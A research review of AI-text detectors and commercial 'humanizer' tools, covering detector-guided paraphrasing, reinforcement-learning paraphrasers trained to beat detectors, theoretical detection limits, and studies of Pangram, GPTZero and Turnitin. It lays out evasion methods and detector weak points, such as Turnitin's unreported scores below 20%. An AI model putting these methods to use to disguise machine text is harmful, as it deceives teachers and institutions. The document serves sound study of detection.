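Cheng and colleagues apply the score earlier, while the paraphraser is still generating text. At each step, the paraphraser proposes several plausible next tokens, a detector scores the text with each one added, and the program keeps the token that makes the text look most human. The score therefore guides hundreds of small choices instead of a single choice among finished paraphrases.

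They used RoBERTa-Large as the guide and then tested the results on other detectors. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for the six detectors that don't rely on a watermark.

| Detector | Unaltered AI text | Ordinary paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 18.2% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
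| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa-Large (the guide) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |

The result for MAGE is the most informative because MAGE was the only one of the six detectors that caught more than a third of the unaltered texts. None of the six is a current commercial product. The guided paraphrases appeared only slightly worse in quality than ordinary ones. GPT-4o rated them 4.48 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.75 for ordinary paraphrases, but a language model's rating is weak evidence of what a teacher would think.

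### Why text that passes one detector often passes others

Cheng and colleagues explain their results by arguing that good detectors all identify human writing in similar ways, because each has to recognize it to avoid false positives. Rewriting a text to look more human to one detector therefore makes it look more human to the others. The perplexity data fit this account. Guidance by RoBERTa-Large brought the paraphrases' perplexity back up to 14.3, close to the human average, even though RoBERTa-Large doesn't measure perplexity. Synonym swapping mostly changes one property of a text, which would explain why it fools Binoculars but makes detection easier for RoBERTa-Large.

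But detectors only partly overlap in what they classify as human writing. MAGE's detection rate fell to 4.5% when MAGE itself guided the rewriting, but only to 29.1% when RoBERTa-Base did. Text that fooled one of the two RoBERTa detectors was especially likely to fool the other, probably because OpenAI trained both on GPT-2's output. Detectors trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, even if none of them models human writing accurately.

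Keeping a detector private may not fully protect a university from humanizers. A vendor could tune its product to evade any public detector, and some of that ability would carry over to the private one.

Guided rewriting can also make AI text score as more human than text by people. This usually happened with RoBERTa-Large, whose AUROC fell to 0.147, far below the 0.5 of random guessing. Someone who knew that a tool had used this guide could reverse the detector's rule and treat unusually human scores as suspicious, which would give an AUROC of 0.853. The reversed rule would fail on ordinary AI text, so it could only supplement the original.

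Another defense is to look for signs that rewriting tends to leave unchanged. Triospect, for example, scores a text's ideas separately from its style. Bao and colleagues tested it on texts humanized by people, commercial tools and language models, and report that it improved AUROC by 22.3% over a strong statistical detector.

### Training a paraphraser against detectors

Guided rewriting needs a detector's score for every candidate token. A developer can avoid this by training a paraphraser in advance with reinforcement learning. The paraphraser rewrites many texts, detectors score the results, and the training program adjusts the paraphraser to make its successful choices more likely. The finished model can then rewrite text without a detector. The training also has to reward keeping the meaning, because a paraphraser trained only to get low detector scores could drift into fluent text that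 no longer matches the original.

Shill and Nandi report that a 2026 system of this kind, StealthRL, reduced the average detection rate to 0.1% at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, the detectors would flag a rewritten AI text about a tenth as often as a human one. Shill and Nandi conclude that paraphrasing still evades detectors when developers design the tool to do so, and that only incidental paraphrasing has stopped working.

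Developers can in turn train detectors against paraphrasers, as RADAR's developers did. In the *RAID* tests, synonyms and paraphrasing each lowered RADAR's score by less than four percentage points. But guided rewriting cut its detection rate by almost two-thirds, because its training had not prepared it for that attack. In the 2025 competition, entrants also did well against most of the attacks they had studied, but *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* reports scores of only about 61% against synonyms and paraphrasing, which change the text too much for simple cleaning to help.

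Each side can therefore train against the other's latest version, and whoever trained last has an advantage. But rewriting may never remove every trace. Shill and Nandi cite two other studies that found recognizable traces of style after an attack. In one of them, rewriting in a different style raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92.

### Is there a limit to detection?

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that if AI text becomes similar enough to human text, no detector can work. Their argument uses total variation distance (TV), which measures how much two sources of text differ. TV ranges from 0, when both sources produce every possible text with the same probability, to 1, when no text could come from both.

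More precisely, TV is the largest possible gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are one such set. AI text falls in that set at the detection rate and human text falls in it at the false positive rate, so the difference between those rates can't exceed TV:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

With a TV of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 1%, even a perfect detector would catch at most 21% of AI texts. AUROC is the average detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. Averaging the limit above, and capping it at 100%, gives:

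AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, that is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Catching 90% of AI texts while flagging 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The inequality is sound, but it is less clear whether TV is small or will become so. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve, and acknowledge that measuring it for real text is extremely difficult. Their evidence comes from two tests. In the first, larger neural networks copied an artificial language of three-token sequences more closely than smaller ones. In the second, larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human text than smaller ones when the vocabulary was reduced to five groups of tokens. The second test is weak because two sources can match on five broad groups and still choose very different words.

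There is also evidence that better models don't always write more like humans. Developers first train a base model to imitate existing text, then train it further to be a helpful chatbot. In the *RAID* tests, this further training made Mistral's text easier to detect. Binoculars caught 62% of the texts by the base version and 92% of those by the chat version.

The inequality also works in reverse, so a good detector proves that TV is large. Huang and colleagues' classifier caught 92% of frontier models' mathematical prose at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so TV for that kind of text must be at least about 0.92. This bound applies only to text that nobody has rewritten. A humanizer may reduce TV considerably, but a detector's failure on humanized text doesn't prove that TV has fallen, because a better detector might still succeed.

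### Does more text solve the problem?

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply that a detector can examine more text. Suppose that 60% of a chatbot's sentences have some feature, such as a certain rhythm, and 40% of a person's do. The TV for a single sentence is 0.2, and a detector that checks only this feature has an AUROC of 0.60. If it counts the feature across 25 independent sentences, the AUROC rises to about 0.93, and with 100 sentences it reaches 0.998.

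They prove that for any two sources that differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of their texts approaches 1 as the collections grow. The amount of text a detector needs is roughly proportional to 1/TV², so halving the distance between the sources quadruples it.

The two results are compatible because Chakraborty and colleagues apply the same AUROC formula to a collection of samples instead of one. A survey from the same year, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), says the original conclusion was too pessimistic because it left out how much text a detector might have. The limit also doesn't apply to evidence other than style. Krishna and colleagues point out that a chatbot company could search its stored outputs for a match, however human the text looked.

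In one set of experiments, giving a simple classifier two samples from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15%, but longer passages remained easier to classify than shorter ones. The experiments used an ordinary paraphraser, so they don't show whether length would help as much against guided rewriting.

The reply also depends on assumptions that suit some cases better than others. The simplest version treats samples as independent, but sentences in one essay share a topic and style, so 100 of them provide less evidence than 100 sentences from unrelated texts. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to related samples and find that a detector then needs more of them. All the samples must also come from the same kind of source, which is a more reasonable assumption for a bot-run social media account, which may have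 thousands of posts, than for a student who writes some paragraphs alone and takes others from a chatbot.

Both results concern the best possible detector, which would use the exact probabilities of a person and a machine producing any given text. Real detectors have to estimate these probabilities from examples, and they may have no examples from a new humanizer.

A humanizer can defeat a detector that has only one essay without making the two sources identical. If it reduced the TV for each sentence from 0.2 to 0.05, the detector in the example above would need about 400 sentences to do as well as it did before with 25, and a 1,500-word essay has only about 75.

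## Do commercial humanizers get past current detectors?

Commercial humanizers get past many current detectors, but the results depend on the humanizer, the detector and the version of each. The detector Pangram missed no more than 5% of humanized texts in one 2025 test and more than 96% in a 2026 test.

Leading detectors rarely miss AI text that nobody has tried to disguise. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality available in June 2026 on 297 passages that frontier models wrote from short prompts. Pangram missed none, Originality one and GPTZero two. When the models read five samples of an author's work and imitated that author, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages. Epoch AI did not use humanizers, so its results are a baseline for judging how well humanizers work.

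Three studies tested commercial detectors on AI text before and after humanizing. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) used student essays, Jabarian and Imas used everyday writing such as news, reviews and résumés, and Karr and colleagues used research abstracts. The table gives the share of AI texts that each detector missed. The ranges for Jabarian and Imas cover different genres and source models, and those for Karr and colleagues cover older and newer abstracts.

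| Texts and date | Humanizer | Detector | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays, January 2025 | Eight fluent tools | GPTZero | 4% | 65% |
| Student essays, January 2025 | Eight fluent tools | DAMAGE (built by Pangram staff) | 0% | 3% |
| Everyday writing, August 2025 | StealthGPT | Pangram | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Everyday writing, August 2025 | StealthGPT | Originality | 0–4% | 2–21% |
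| Everyday writing, August 2025 | StealthGPT | GPTZero | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| Research abstracts, August 2026 | Undetectable AI | Pangram | 14–19% | 97–98% |
| Research abstracts, August 2026 | Undetectable AI | GPTZero | 38–44% | 96% |

GPTZero did badly against humanizers in all three tests. Pangram's results are harder to explain.

### Training a detector on humanized text

Masrour, Emi and Spero, who all worked for Pangram, examined 19 tools, from general paraphrasers such as QuillBot to dedicated humanizers. They sorted the tools into three groups by how fluent the output was and how well it kept the meaning. They experimented only on the best eight, including StealthGPT, because fluent rewrites are the hardest to spot by eye. They put Undetectable AI in the lowest group because its output read like elementary school writing and contained typos.

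They then trained two classifiers on top of the same language model. They trained one only on ordinary human and AI texts, and the other, called DAMAGE, on those texts plus a small number of humanized ones, as many as a basic one-month subscription to each website would produce. The humanized texts made up less than 1% of the training data, so the team repeated them 18 times.

The team ran both human and AI texts through humanizers, and labeled the rewritten human texts as human. If only AI texts had been humanized, the classifier could have learned to treat any trace of a humanizer as a sign of AI authorship. DAMAGE instead had to learn signs of human or AI authorship that survived the rewriting. A version trained without the humanized human texts caught 95.6% of humanized AI essays, compared with 97.5% for the final version.

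At their default thresholds, DAMAGE caught 97.5% of humanized AI essays and the ordinary classifier caught 73%. But DAMAGE also wrongly flagged 3.4% of human essays, compared with 0.27% for the ordinary classifier. When both were set to a false positive rate of 5%, which no university could accept, DAMAGE caught 98.3% and the ordinary classifier 95.7%. Training on humanized text therefore helped, but most of the gap at the default thresholds came from DAMAGE flagging all essays more readily.

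The ordinary classifier scored 95.7% even though it had not been trained on any humanized text, probably in part because many humanizers are themselves language models. Masrour and colleagues used a trick to extract one popular tool's hidden instructions, which were for a language model to paraphrase text in a conversational tone. Text from such a tool would still have some of the patterns that the classifier had learned from other models' writing.

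The team also attacked its own detector. They paired humanized essays that the detector had missed with the AI essays they came from, then trained GPT-4o on the pairs to rewrite text in the same way. DAMAGE still caught 93.2% of GPT-4o's rewrites at its default threshold. This was a fairly mild attack, because GPT-4o learned from tools whose output DAMAGE had already trained on and got no feedback on its own attempts. A paraphraser like StealthRL, which learns from detectors' scores on its own rewrites, would be a harder test.

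### Setting a cap on false accusations

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a matching passage for each. They then ran every AI passage through StealthGPT on its default setting. The detector Pangram caught all the humanized novel excerpts and résumés. It did worst on short product reviews, where it missed at most 5%. GPTZero missed more than half the passages in most combinations of genre and model. OpenAI's old RoBERTa-Base detector did worst overall, missing up to 95%.

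To compare detectors fairly, Jabarian and Imas propose a "policy cap", a maximum false positive rate that an institution chooses in advance. A score of 0.9 from one detector may not mean the same as 0.9 from another, so using the same threshold for both would be misleading. The institution instead adjusts each detector's threshold separately. If τ is the threshold and α is the cap, it chooses τ to

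minimize the false negative rate at τ, subject to: false positive rate at τ ≤ α

It then picks the detector that misses the least AI text within the cap.

The next table gives the share of AI text that each detector missed under two caps. The ranges cover the four source models. StealthGPT had not rewritten these texts, so the figures don't show how well the detectors would catch humanized text under the same caps.

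| Detector | Missed at a 0.5% cap | Missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality | 1–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–3% |

GPTZero's 100% figure is misleading. It wrongly flagged about 14 of the 1,992 human passages (0.71%) at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, because it gave nearly every passage a score close to 0 or 1. It could only get under 0.5% by flagging nothing. With a 1% cap on false positives, GPTZero would be nearly as good as Pangram on undisguised text.

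The sample was also too small to test the strictest cap on false positives that Jabarian and Imas tried, 0.01%. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of the 1,992 passages, but that is already a rate of 0.05%. To check that a detector makes no more than one false accusation in 10,000, an institution would have to test it on tens of thousands of human texts.

### Undetectable AI against Pangram and GPTZero

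The full study by Karr and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame covered 642 abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini produced three versions of each abstract: a polished copy, a rewrite that used the whole paper for reference, and a new abstract written from the paper alone. Version 11 of Undetectable AI then humanized everything. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of the humanized AI versions.

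Counting polished abstracts as AI text is debatable and explains many of the misses before humanizing, but it can't explain the misses afterwards. Among the recent papers, Pangram flagged only about 34 of 1,008 humanized AI versions. Twelve of those were polished abstracts, so at most about 22 were abstracts that Gemini wrote from scratch. That means Pangram missed at least 93% of the from-scratch abstracts after humanizing, compared with 3% before.

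A slightly lower threshold would probably have made little difference. The humanized versions of recent abstracts had an average Pangram score of 0.03 to 0.04. The few texts that Pangram still flagged are enough to account for nearly all of that average, so the rest must have scored close to zero.

Using two detectors would not have helped much either. Pangram and GPTZero tended to give high scores to the same texts before they were humanized, with a correlation of more than 0.7, but the correlation afterwards was below 0.2. A university that ran both detectors on the humanized versions and acted on a flag from either would have caught at most about 7% of them.

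Undetectable AI did far worse two months later. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) reports the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard that runs 33 AI texts through 11 commercial humanizers and scores the output with seven commercial detectors. On average, the detectors gave Undetectable AI's output a 13% probability of being human, the lowest of the 11. None of the detectors can have been completely fooled, because a single detector rating every text 100% human would have raised the average to at least 14%. Nine of the other ten tools averaged between 60% (StealthGPT) and 96% (WriteHuman).

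### Open and free detectors

Detectors that researchers release publicly are easy to beat. Bao and colleagues built Humanize-16K, a collection drawn from student essays, stories, news and introductions to scientific papers, with 8,000 human texts, 4,000 AI texts by six models, and 4,000 humanized AI texts. At a false positive rate of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT caught 81% of the AI texts before humanizing and 31% afterwards. Binoculars fell from 83% to 30%, and the team's own method, Triospect, fell from 84% to 44%.

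Only 765 of the humanized texts came from commercial tools (Humbot, BypassGPT and Undetectable AI). Human editors produced 250, and language models told to vary the style or imitate a sample produced most of the rest. The commercial tools' texts were the hardest to detect. Fast-DetectGPT still recognized most of the hand-edited texts, even though the editors had changed more than half of each one. The averages for the whole collection therefore probably understate how well the commercial tools evade these detectors.

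Masrour and colleagues got a similar result for Binoculars with different tools and texts. Binoculars detected 94% of AI essays before humanizing and 28% afterwards, at a false positive rate of 5%. The weakness of open statistical detectors is one of the best-supported findings in this area, but none of the Humanize-16K results covers a commercial detector.

Some detectors that students can easily use to check their own work are also weak against certain humanizers. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of AI Text Humanising Tools in Reducing AI Detection*, Epaphras and Mtenzi (2026) ran ChatGPT and Gemini texts repeatedly through three tools and checked the output with detectors from QuillBot, ZeroGPT and Scribbr. The average detection rate was 2% for WriteHuman, 64% for Writesonic and 94% for QuillBot's paraphraser. Further rounds of rewriting sometimes made Writesonic's and QuillBot's output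 easier to detect. The test was small, with 18 QuillBot outputs, but the gap between WriteHuman and QuillBot is too large to be due to chance. The result also fits WriteHuman's first place on the October leaderboard.

### Why the results conflict

The best explanation for Pangram's opposite results is that its developers had trained it on StealthGPT but not on Undetectable AI. DAMAGE used output from eight humanizers, including StealthGPT, seven months before Jabarian and Imas published their test. Masrour and colleagues had left out Undetectable AI because its writing was so poor. If Pangram chose the training data for its commercial detector the same way, that data included the humanizer Jabarian and Imas tested but not the one Karr and colleagues tested. Outsiders can't confirm this without knowing which humanizers Pangram used to train each version.

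Both products had also changed between the tests. Undetectable AI had reached version 11 by the time of the abstracts study and had presumably improved since Masrour and colleagues found it making typos. Karr and colleagues tested Pangram 3.2, but Pangram had already released versions 3.3 and 4 when they presented their paper at the end of August 2026, so universities could no longer assume that the figures applied to the version they were using.

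Undetectable AI may have scored poorly in October because detectors had caught up with it, or because the test was different. The leaderboard used essays, emails, marketing copy and news, while Karr and colleagues used abstracts and chose settings for doctoral-level articles. Rescoring their humanized abstracts with Pangram 4 would be a simple way to tell these explanations apart.

AI-written scientific prose is generally harder to detect. In Epoch AI's test of imitated styles, the three detectors missed 24% to 29% of scientific passages but only 1% to 5% of fiction. Abstracts are also short, averaging about 180 words before humanizing in the Notre Dame study. But style and length can explain only a small part of a 97% miss rate. Pangram caught nearly all the abstracts that Gemini wrote from scratch, and it caught at least 95% of StealthGPT's product reviews, whose originals averaged about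 80 words.

GPTZero's results differ partly because of the threshold used. At its default setting, it caught 35% of the humanized student essays and wrongly flagged 1.5% of human ones. When Masrour and colleagues set it to a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 60%. Results also depend on how a "mixed" verdict is counted. Epoch AI counted it as a miss because AI had written the whole passage. If it had counted "mixed" as a catch, Pangram's miss rate on imitated styles would have been 6% instead of 10%.

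The leaderboard averages scores from seven detectors, so its percentages are not miss rates. An average of 60% could mean that some detectors rated the text as clearly human and others as clearly AI, or that all seven gave scores near the middle. The leaderboard also includes no human-written texts, so a detector that labeled everything AI would appear to perform perfectly.

*DAMAGE* calls for some caution because Pangram's employees chose the humanizers, built the detector and reported its success. But funding doesn't explain why the other two studies disagree. Jabarian and Imas declared no financial conflicts and had funding from the University of Chicago and a Google research program, yet Pangram did very well in their test. Karr and colleagues, who thanked Pangram for the use of its software, found that it did very poorly. The choice of humanizer probably matters more than who funds the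 study. A detector company can get a good result by testing its detector on a humanizer it was trained on, and a humanizer company can do the same by choosing a detector that wasn't trained on its latest version.

### Turnitin's detection of humanized text

Turnitin matters more to many students than Pangram or GPTZero because their universities already use it. Turnitin (2025) announced on 27 August 2025 that its AI detector could now recognize text from "AI bypassers", its name for humanizers. The company had added detection of AI paraphrasing in July 2024, arguing that writers who paraphrase AI text probably want to hide their use of AI.

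Turnitin's method appears to resemble Pangram's. In Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025), Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, said that humanizers leave "a statistical trace that can be learned and detected", and that Turnitin studied the output of leading humanizers and trained its model to recognize their patterns. She put the AI detector's false positive rate at less than 1%, but gave no figure for the share of humanized essays it catches.

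Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the new feature on text from named commercial humanizers. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes the closest substitute, a study in which Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic who also runs an AI company, gave Turnitin 81 essays with varying amounts of AI text. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays, but it often overestimated the AI share of essays that were 15% to 40% AI-written and consistently underestimated it in essays that were at least 70% AI-written. Because the study tested mixed authorship, it doesn't show how Turnitin handles humanizers.

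Turnitin also accepts missing some AI writing. Josh Johnston, its vice-president of AI, told Times Higher Education that it doesn't report AI scores below 20%, to reduce unfounded accusations. A humanizer therefore doesn't need to disguise a whole essay. If Turnitin recognized only 15% of a fully AI-generated essay as AI-written, the teacher would see no percentage.

Teachers would find it hard to assess Turnitin's new feature from their own students' work, because they can't tell whether it was responsible for a highlighted paragraph. According to the University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI detection update* (2025), the feature didn't change the appearance of Turnitin's reports or the highlighting in them.

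A test by Wang and colleagues provides some evidence for the statistical trace that Chechitelli described. They gave the leaderboard texts to Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, and asked it who had produced each one. Jev gave humanized texts an average AI probability of 88%, compared with 93% for the originals. For WriteHuman, whose output the commercial detectors had rated 96% likely to be human, the figure was 86%. But Jev also tends to misclassify human writing as AI, and did so for 24% of the human originals in a separate test on prose from US federal agencies. Its answers suggest that humanized text still has recognizable features, but with that error rate a university could not use Jev to accuse anyone.

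### How long does an advantage last?

A detector company can subscribe to a humanizer, run AI texts through it and add the output to its training data. The humanizer's developer can then test its output on the retrained detector, see what no longer passes and release a new version. Neither company needs the other's cooperation, and subscribing to the other's product costs little compared with developing its own.

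As a detector company trains on more humanizers, keeping false positives low gets harder. When Masrour and colleagues trained their detector on all the tools they had tracked instead of only the best eight, detection of humanized essays rose from 97.5% to 98.9%, but the share of human essays wrongly flagged also rose, from about 3.5% to 6%. This may be because the clumsy output of weak humanizers resembles the work of inexperienced human writers. If so, training on that output could cause more students who write awkward English to be wrongly flagged, even if they have never used a humanizer.

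Detectors also have an advantage because they can improve after a student has handed in an essay and can no longer change it. The University of Bristol told staff they would have to resubmit older work to Turnitin to use the new detection on it. An essay that passed in July 2025 could therefore fail if resubmitted in September. The risk to the student depends on whether anyone rechecks old work, and a university would need a reason to reopen thousands of marked essays.

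A humanizer's advantage over a particular detector probably lasts months rather than years. Pangram went from version 3.0 to version 4 in about seven months, so text from a humanizer tuned to one version could soon be checked by another. Turnitin added humanizer detection 13 months after it added detection of AI paraphrasing. Undetectable AI's sharp drop in evading detection between the August study and the October leaderboard also fits this estimate, but the two tests used different texts and settings. Release dates show only how often a company updates its product, and a new version may not be any better at detecting a particular humanizer.

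Jabarian and Imas expected their results to go out of date and recommended regular public audits, similar to regulators' stress tests of banks. A good audit would run the same AI essays through the latest version of each humanizer every month, keep every batch, and rescore all the old batches whenever a detector changed. Suppose a detector catches 10% of the March batch in March, and its June version catches 90% of that same batch. The March humanizer's advantage would have lasted at most three months. If the June detector caught only 10% of the June batch, the updated humanizer would have regained its advantage.

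The audit would also need plenty of human writing, including work by students and by people writing in a second language. If a detector wrongly flagged none of around 3,000 human essays, we could be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. The monthly leaderboard is the closest thing to such an audit, but its 33 AI texts are too few for precise estimates. A detector that caught 30 of 33 could have a true detection rate from about 76% to 97%.

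## What does humanizing do to the text, and can readers still tell?

Humanizing often changes facts as well as style. In their November 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues compared the rewrites from the leaderboard's October cycle with the original texts. Each of the 11 commercial tools changed or dropped at least one number, name or quotation in 35% to 65% of the texts that contained any.

### Numbers, names and quotations

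The October cycle produced 363 rewrites. Twenty of its 33 original texts contained details that a program could check: 56 numbers and dates, 23 names of people or organizations, and 15 passages in quotation marks. The program compares numbers by value, so "$1.9 billion" matches "1,900 million". It counts a name as kept if a recognizable part, such as the surname, remains. A quotation must reappear word for word, apart from capitals and punctuation.

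The table lists the tools from best to worst at evading detectors. The second column is each tool's average detector score from the leaderboard.

| Tool | Rated human | Texts with a change (of 20) | Numbers changed (of 56) | Names changed (of 23) | Quotations changed (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WriteHuman | 96% | 13 | 13 | 8 | 15 |
| UndetectedGPT | 87% | 7 | 7 | 1 | 13 |
| CleverHumanizer | 81% | 10 | 7 | 5 | 14 |
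| AIHumanize | 79% | 13 | 11 | 2 | 15 |
| GPTinf | 79% | 9 | 8 | 1 | 15 |
| HIX Bypass | 77% | 7 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| SuperHumanizer | 74% | 7 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| SmartHumanizer | 69% | 8 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| StealthGPT | 60% | 11 | 13 | 6 | 14 |
| Rehumanize | 18% | 9 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Undetectable AI | 13% | 11 | 5 | 1 | 12 |

Together, the tools altered about 12% of the numbers, 14% of the names and 90% of the quotations. Only six of the 15 quotations were statements by named people, though. Most of the others were phrases, such as sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion, that a tool can reword without making the text false. Even with quotations excluded, 10 of the 11 tools changed a number or name in more than a fifth of the texts. WriteHuman did so in 58% of them, and the one exception, HIX Bypass, in 11%.

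The program wrongly flags some changes and misses others. A second AI system reviewed 20 pairs of texts, agreed with 26 of the 31 changes the program had flagged, and found two more. Some of the disputed changes were harmless, such as "two decades" becoming "twenty years". No human checked the results. With only 20 texts per tool, the ranking is uncertain. WriteHuman's true rate of altered texts could be anywhere from 43% to 82%, and HIX Bypass's from 18% to 57%. In the September cycle, which used different texts, the tools' rates ranged from 19% to 50%.

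### Why similarity scores miss these errors

The leaderboard does score how well each tool keeps the meaning, but it uses embeddings, which are poor at catching small errors. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. A common way to compare two vectors, a and b, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

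A score of 1 means that the two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Since one vector summarizes the whole text, a single wrong detail barely moves it. If, as a simplification, the vector for a 300-token text is the average of its tokens' vectors, a changed figure affects only one three-hundredth of that average. Even that effect may be small, because "15%" and "50%" appear in similar sentences and so tend to have similar vectors. A reworded quotation can also score highly, since its meaning may be the same even though the speaker never used those words.

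An invented example shows how a fact can change while every figure survives:

- **Before:** The council cut the library budget by 12% in 2024, to £3.1 million.
- **After:** In 2024 the council cut £3.1 million from the library budget, a drop of 12%.

In the original, the libraries lose about £420,000 and keep £3.1 million, but in the rewrite they lose £3.1 million. The two sentences would probably get a very high similarity score. Wang and colleagues' program wouldn't flag the change, because it checks only whether a number is still present, not what it describes. Their audit therefore misses some errors of this kind.

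### Do tools that evade better distort more?

Heavier rewriting might help a tool fool more detectors but also make it lose more details. To test this, Wang and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the tools' rankings for evasion and for keeping details. A value of −1 would mean that better evaders always kept fewer details, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was −0.46 (95% confidence interval −0.65 to 0.08), which suggests a tradeoff but doesn't establish one, because the interval includes 0.

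WriteHuman fits the expected pattern, since it evaded detectors best and changed numbers and names the most. Undetectable AI doesn't fit, because it was the worst at evasion but still changed details in more than half the texts. HIX Bypass evaded detectors fairly well and kept every name, which suggests that a tool can disguise a text without damaging many of its facts.

Wang and colleagues also tested an open humanizer, which preserved details better than the commercial tools. It is instructed to leave every fact, number, name and quotation unchanged. On AI-styled versions of prose from US federal agencies, it kept at least 97% of numbers and almost 99% of names, but it reworded at least 12 of 18 quotations, most of which were statements by named people. The leaderboard used different texts, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for the commercial tools.

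### Grammar, vocabulary and tone

Masrour and colleagues read samples from each of their 19 tools and found damage that a fact checker would not measure. The worst tools inserted nonsense such as "CGSizeMake pp 18-23" or a row of question marks in the middle of a sentence. One added a citation, "(Westwood, 2013)", to a source that doesn't exist. The fake citation may be the most dangerous of these errors for a student, because it looks normal on a quick read but a teacher who looks it up will find nothing.

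Other tools simplified the style. AIHumanizer.com turned university-level prose into middle-school prose, and Ghost AI split every sentence into single-clause statements. BypassGPT mostly swapped in synonyms, some of which didn't fit the context. The best tools kept the original's tone and level of vocabulary.

To measure the damage, the team asked GPT-4o whether each original or its rewrite was more fluent. It chose the rewrite 26% of the time for the best eight tools, 15% for the middle four and 3% for the worst seven. If humanizing didn't affect fluency, the figure would be about 50%. GPT-4o may prefer prose that resembles its own, which would make the rewrites look worse than they are, but that can't explain the nonsense phrases.

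Tools have changed since that January 2025 audit, which put HIX Bypass in the worst group for producing "dense pockets of nonsensical text". More recent trials are less systematic. In August 2026, Amanda Caswell gave several tools a ChatGPT paragraph about dog domestication for Tom's Guide's *I tested popular AI humanizers*. Rehumanize changed "at least 15,000 years ago" to "centuries ago". She also complained that Grammarly's humanizer chose longer and stranger words, but the rewrite she printed is mostly plainer than the original, with "came from" in place of "descended from". SlashGear's *Do AI Humanizers Actually Work?* reports many synonyms that made no sense in context, along with some rewrites no worse than ChatGPT's version.

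### Readers who often use chatbots

Some people can still recognize AI text after humanizing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired five freelancers who often used chatbots for writing or editing to read 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and chatbots wrote the other half to match the headlines of those articles. The freelancers received no training or feedback, but their majority vote was right on 299 articles. The one error was on an AI article that had not been humanized.

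For the final round, Russell and colleagues paid the freelancers to list the clues they looked for. They turned the lists into instructions and had OpenAI's o1-pro write 30 articles that avoided those clues. The freelancers' majority vote was right on all 60 articles, while GPTZero flagged 14 of the 30 humanized ones.

Individual readers were much less reliable than the group. On average, a reader caught 74% of the humanized articles and wrongly flagged 7% of the human ones. Those figures are more relevant to a university than the group's results, because one teacher usually marks each essay. Readers also varied widely. One caught all 30 humanized articles without wrongly flagging any human ones, while another caught 27 but wrongly flagged seven of the 30 human articles. A third, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, caught none.

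Five readers are also a small sample, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top scorer. The chatbots date from 2024 and the humanizer was the team's own, so the results don't show how well such readers would detect text from current models or commercial humanizers.

The freelancers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. Humanizing made vocabulary a less useful clue. They cited it in 57% of correct explanations for ordinary o1-pro articles, but 42% for humanized ones. The humanized articles still had other AI habits, such as giving people titles like "Dr." and "Prof." far more often than journalists do.

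### Ordinary readers, teachers and reviewers

Most people are bad at recognizing AI text even when nobody has humanized it. Russell and colleagues also tested four people who didn't use chatbots for writing. They caught 57% of GPT-4o's articles but wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.4.

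Larger studies mostly agree. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether AI had written self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies of text, images and voices. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly better than chance. One came from 576 readers of Hungarian stories, who were right 66% of the time. The other came from a small study of online conversations, in which participants were right 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that they might be talking to a chatbot and 52% of the time if they didn't.

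Ramos's count probably understates how well people can spot AI writing. He based each study's margin of error on the number of readers, not the number of texts they judged, so studies with few readers could hardly ever count as clearly better than chance. In one of them, two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy program identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. But professional experience often doesn't help. Trainee teachers correctly classified 49.9% of school essays, and experienced surgeons correctly classified 54% of full-length research manuscripts.

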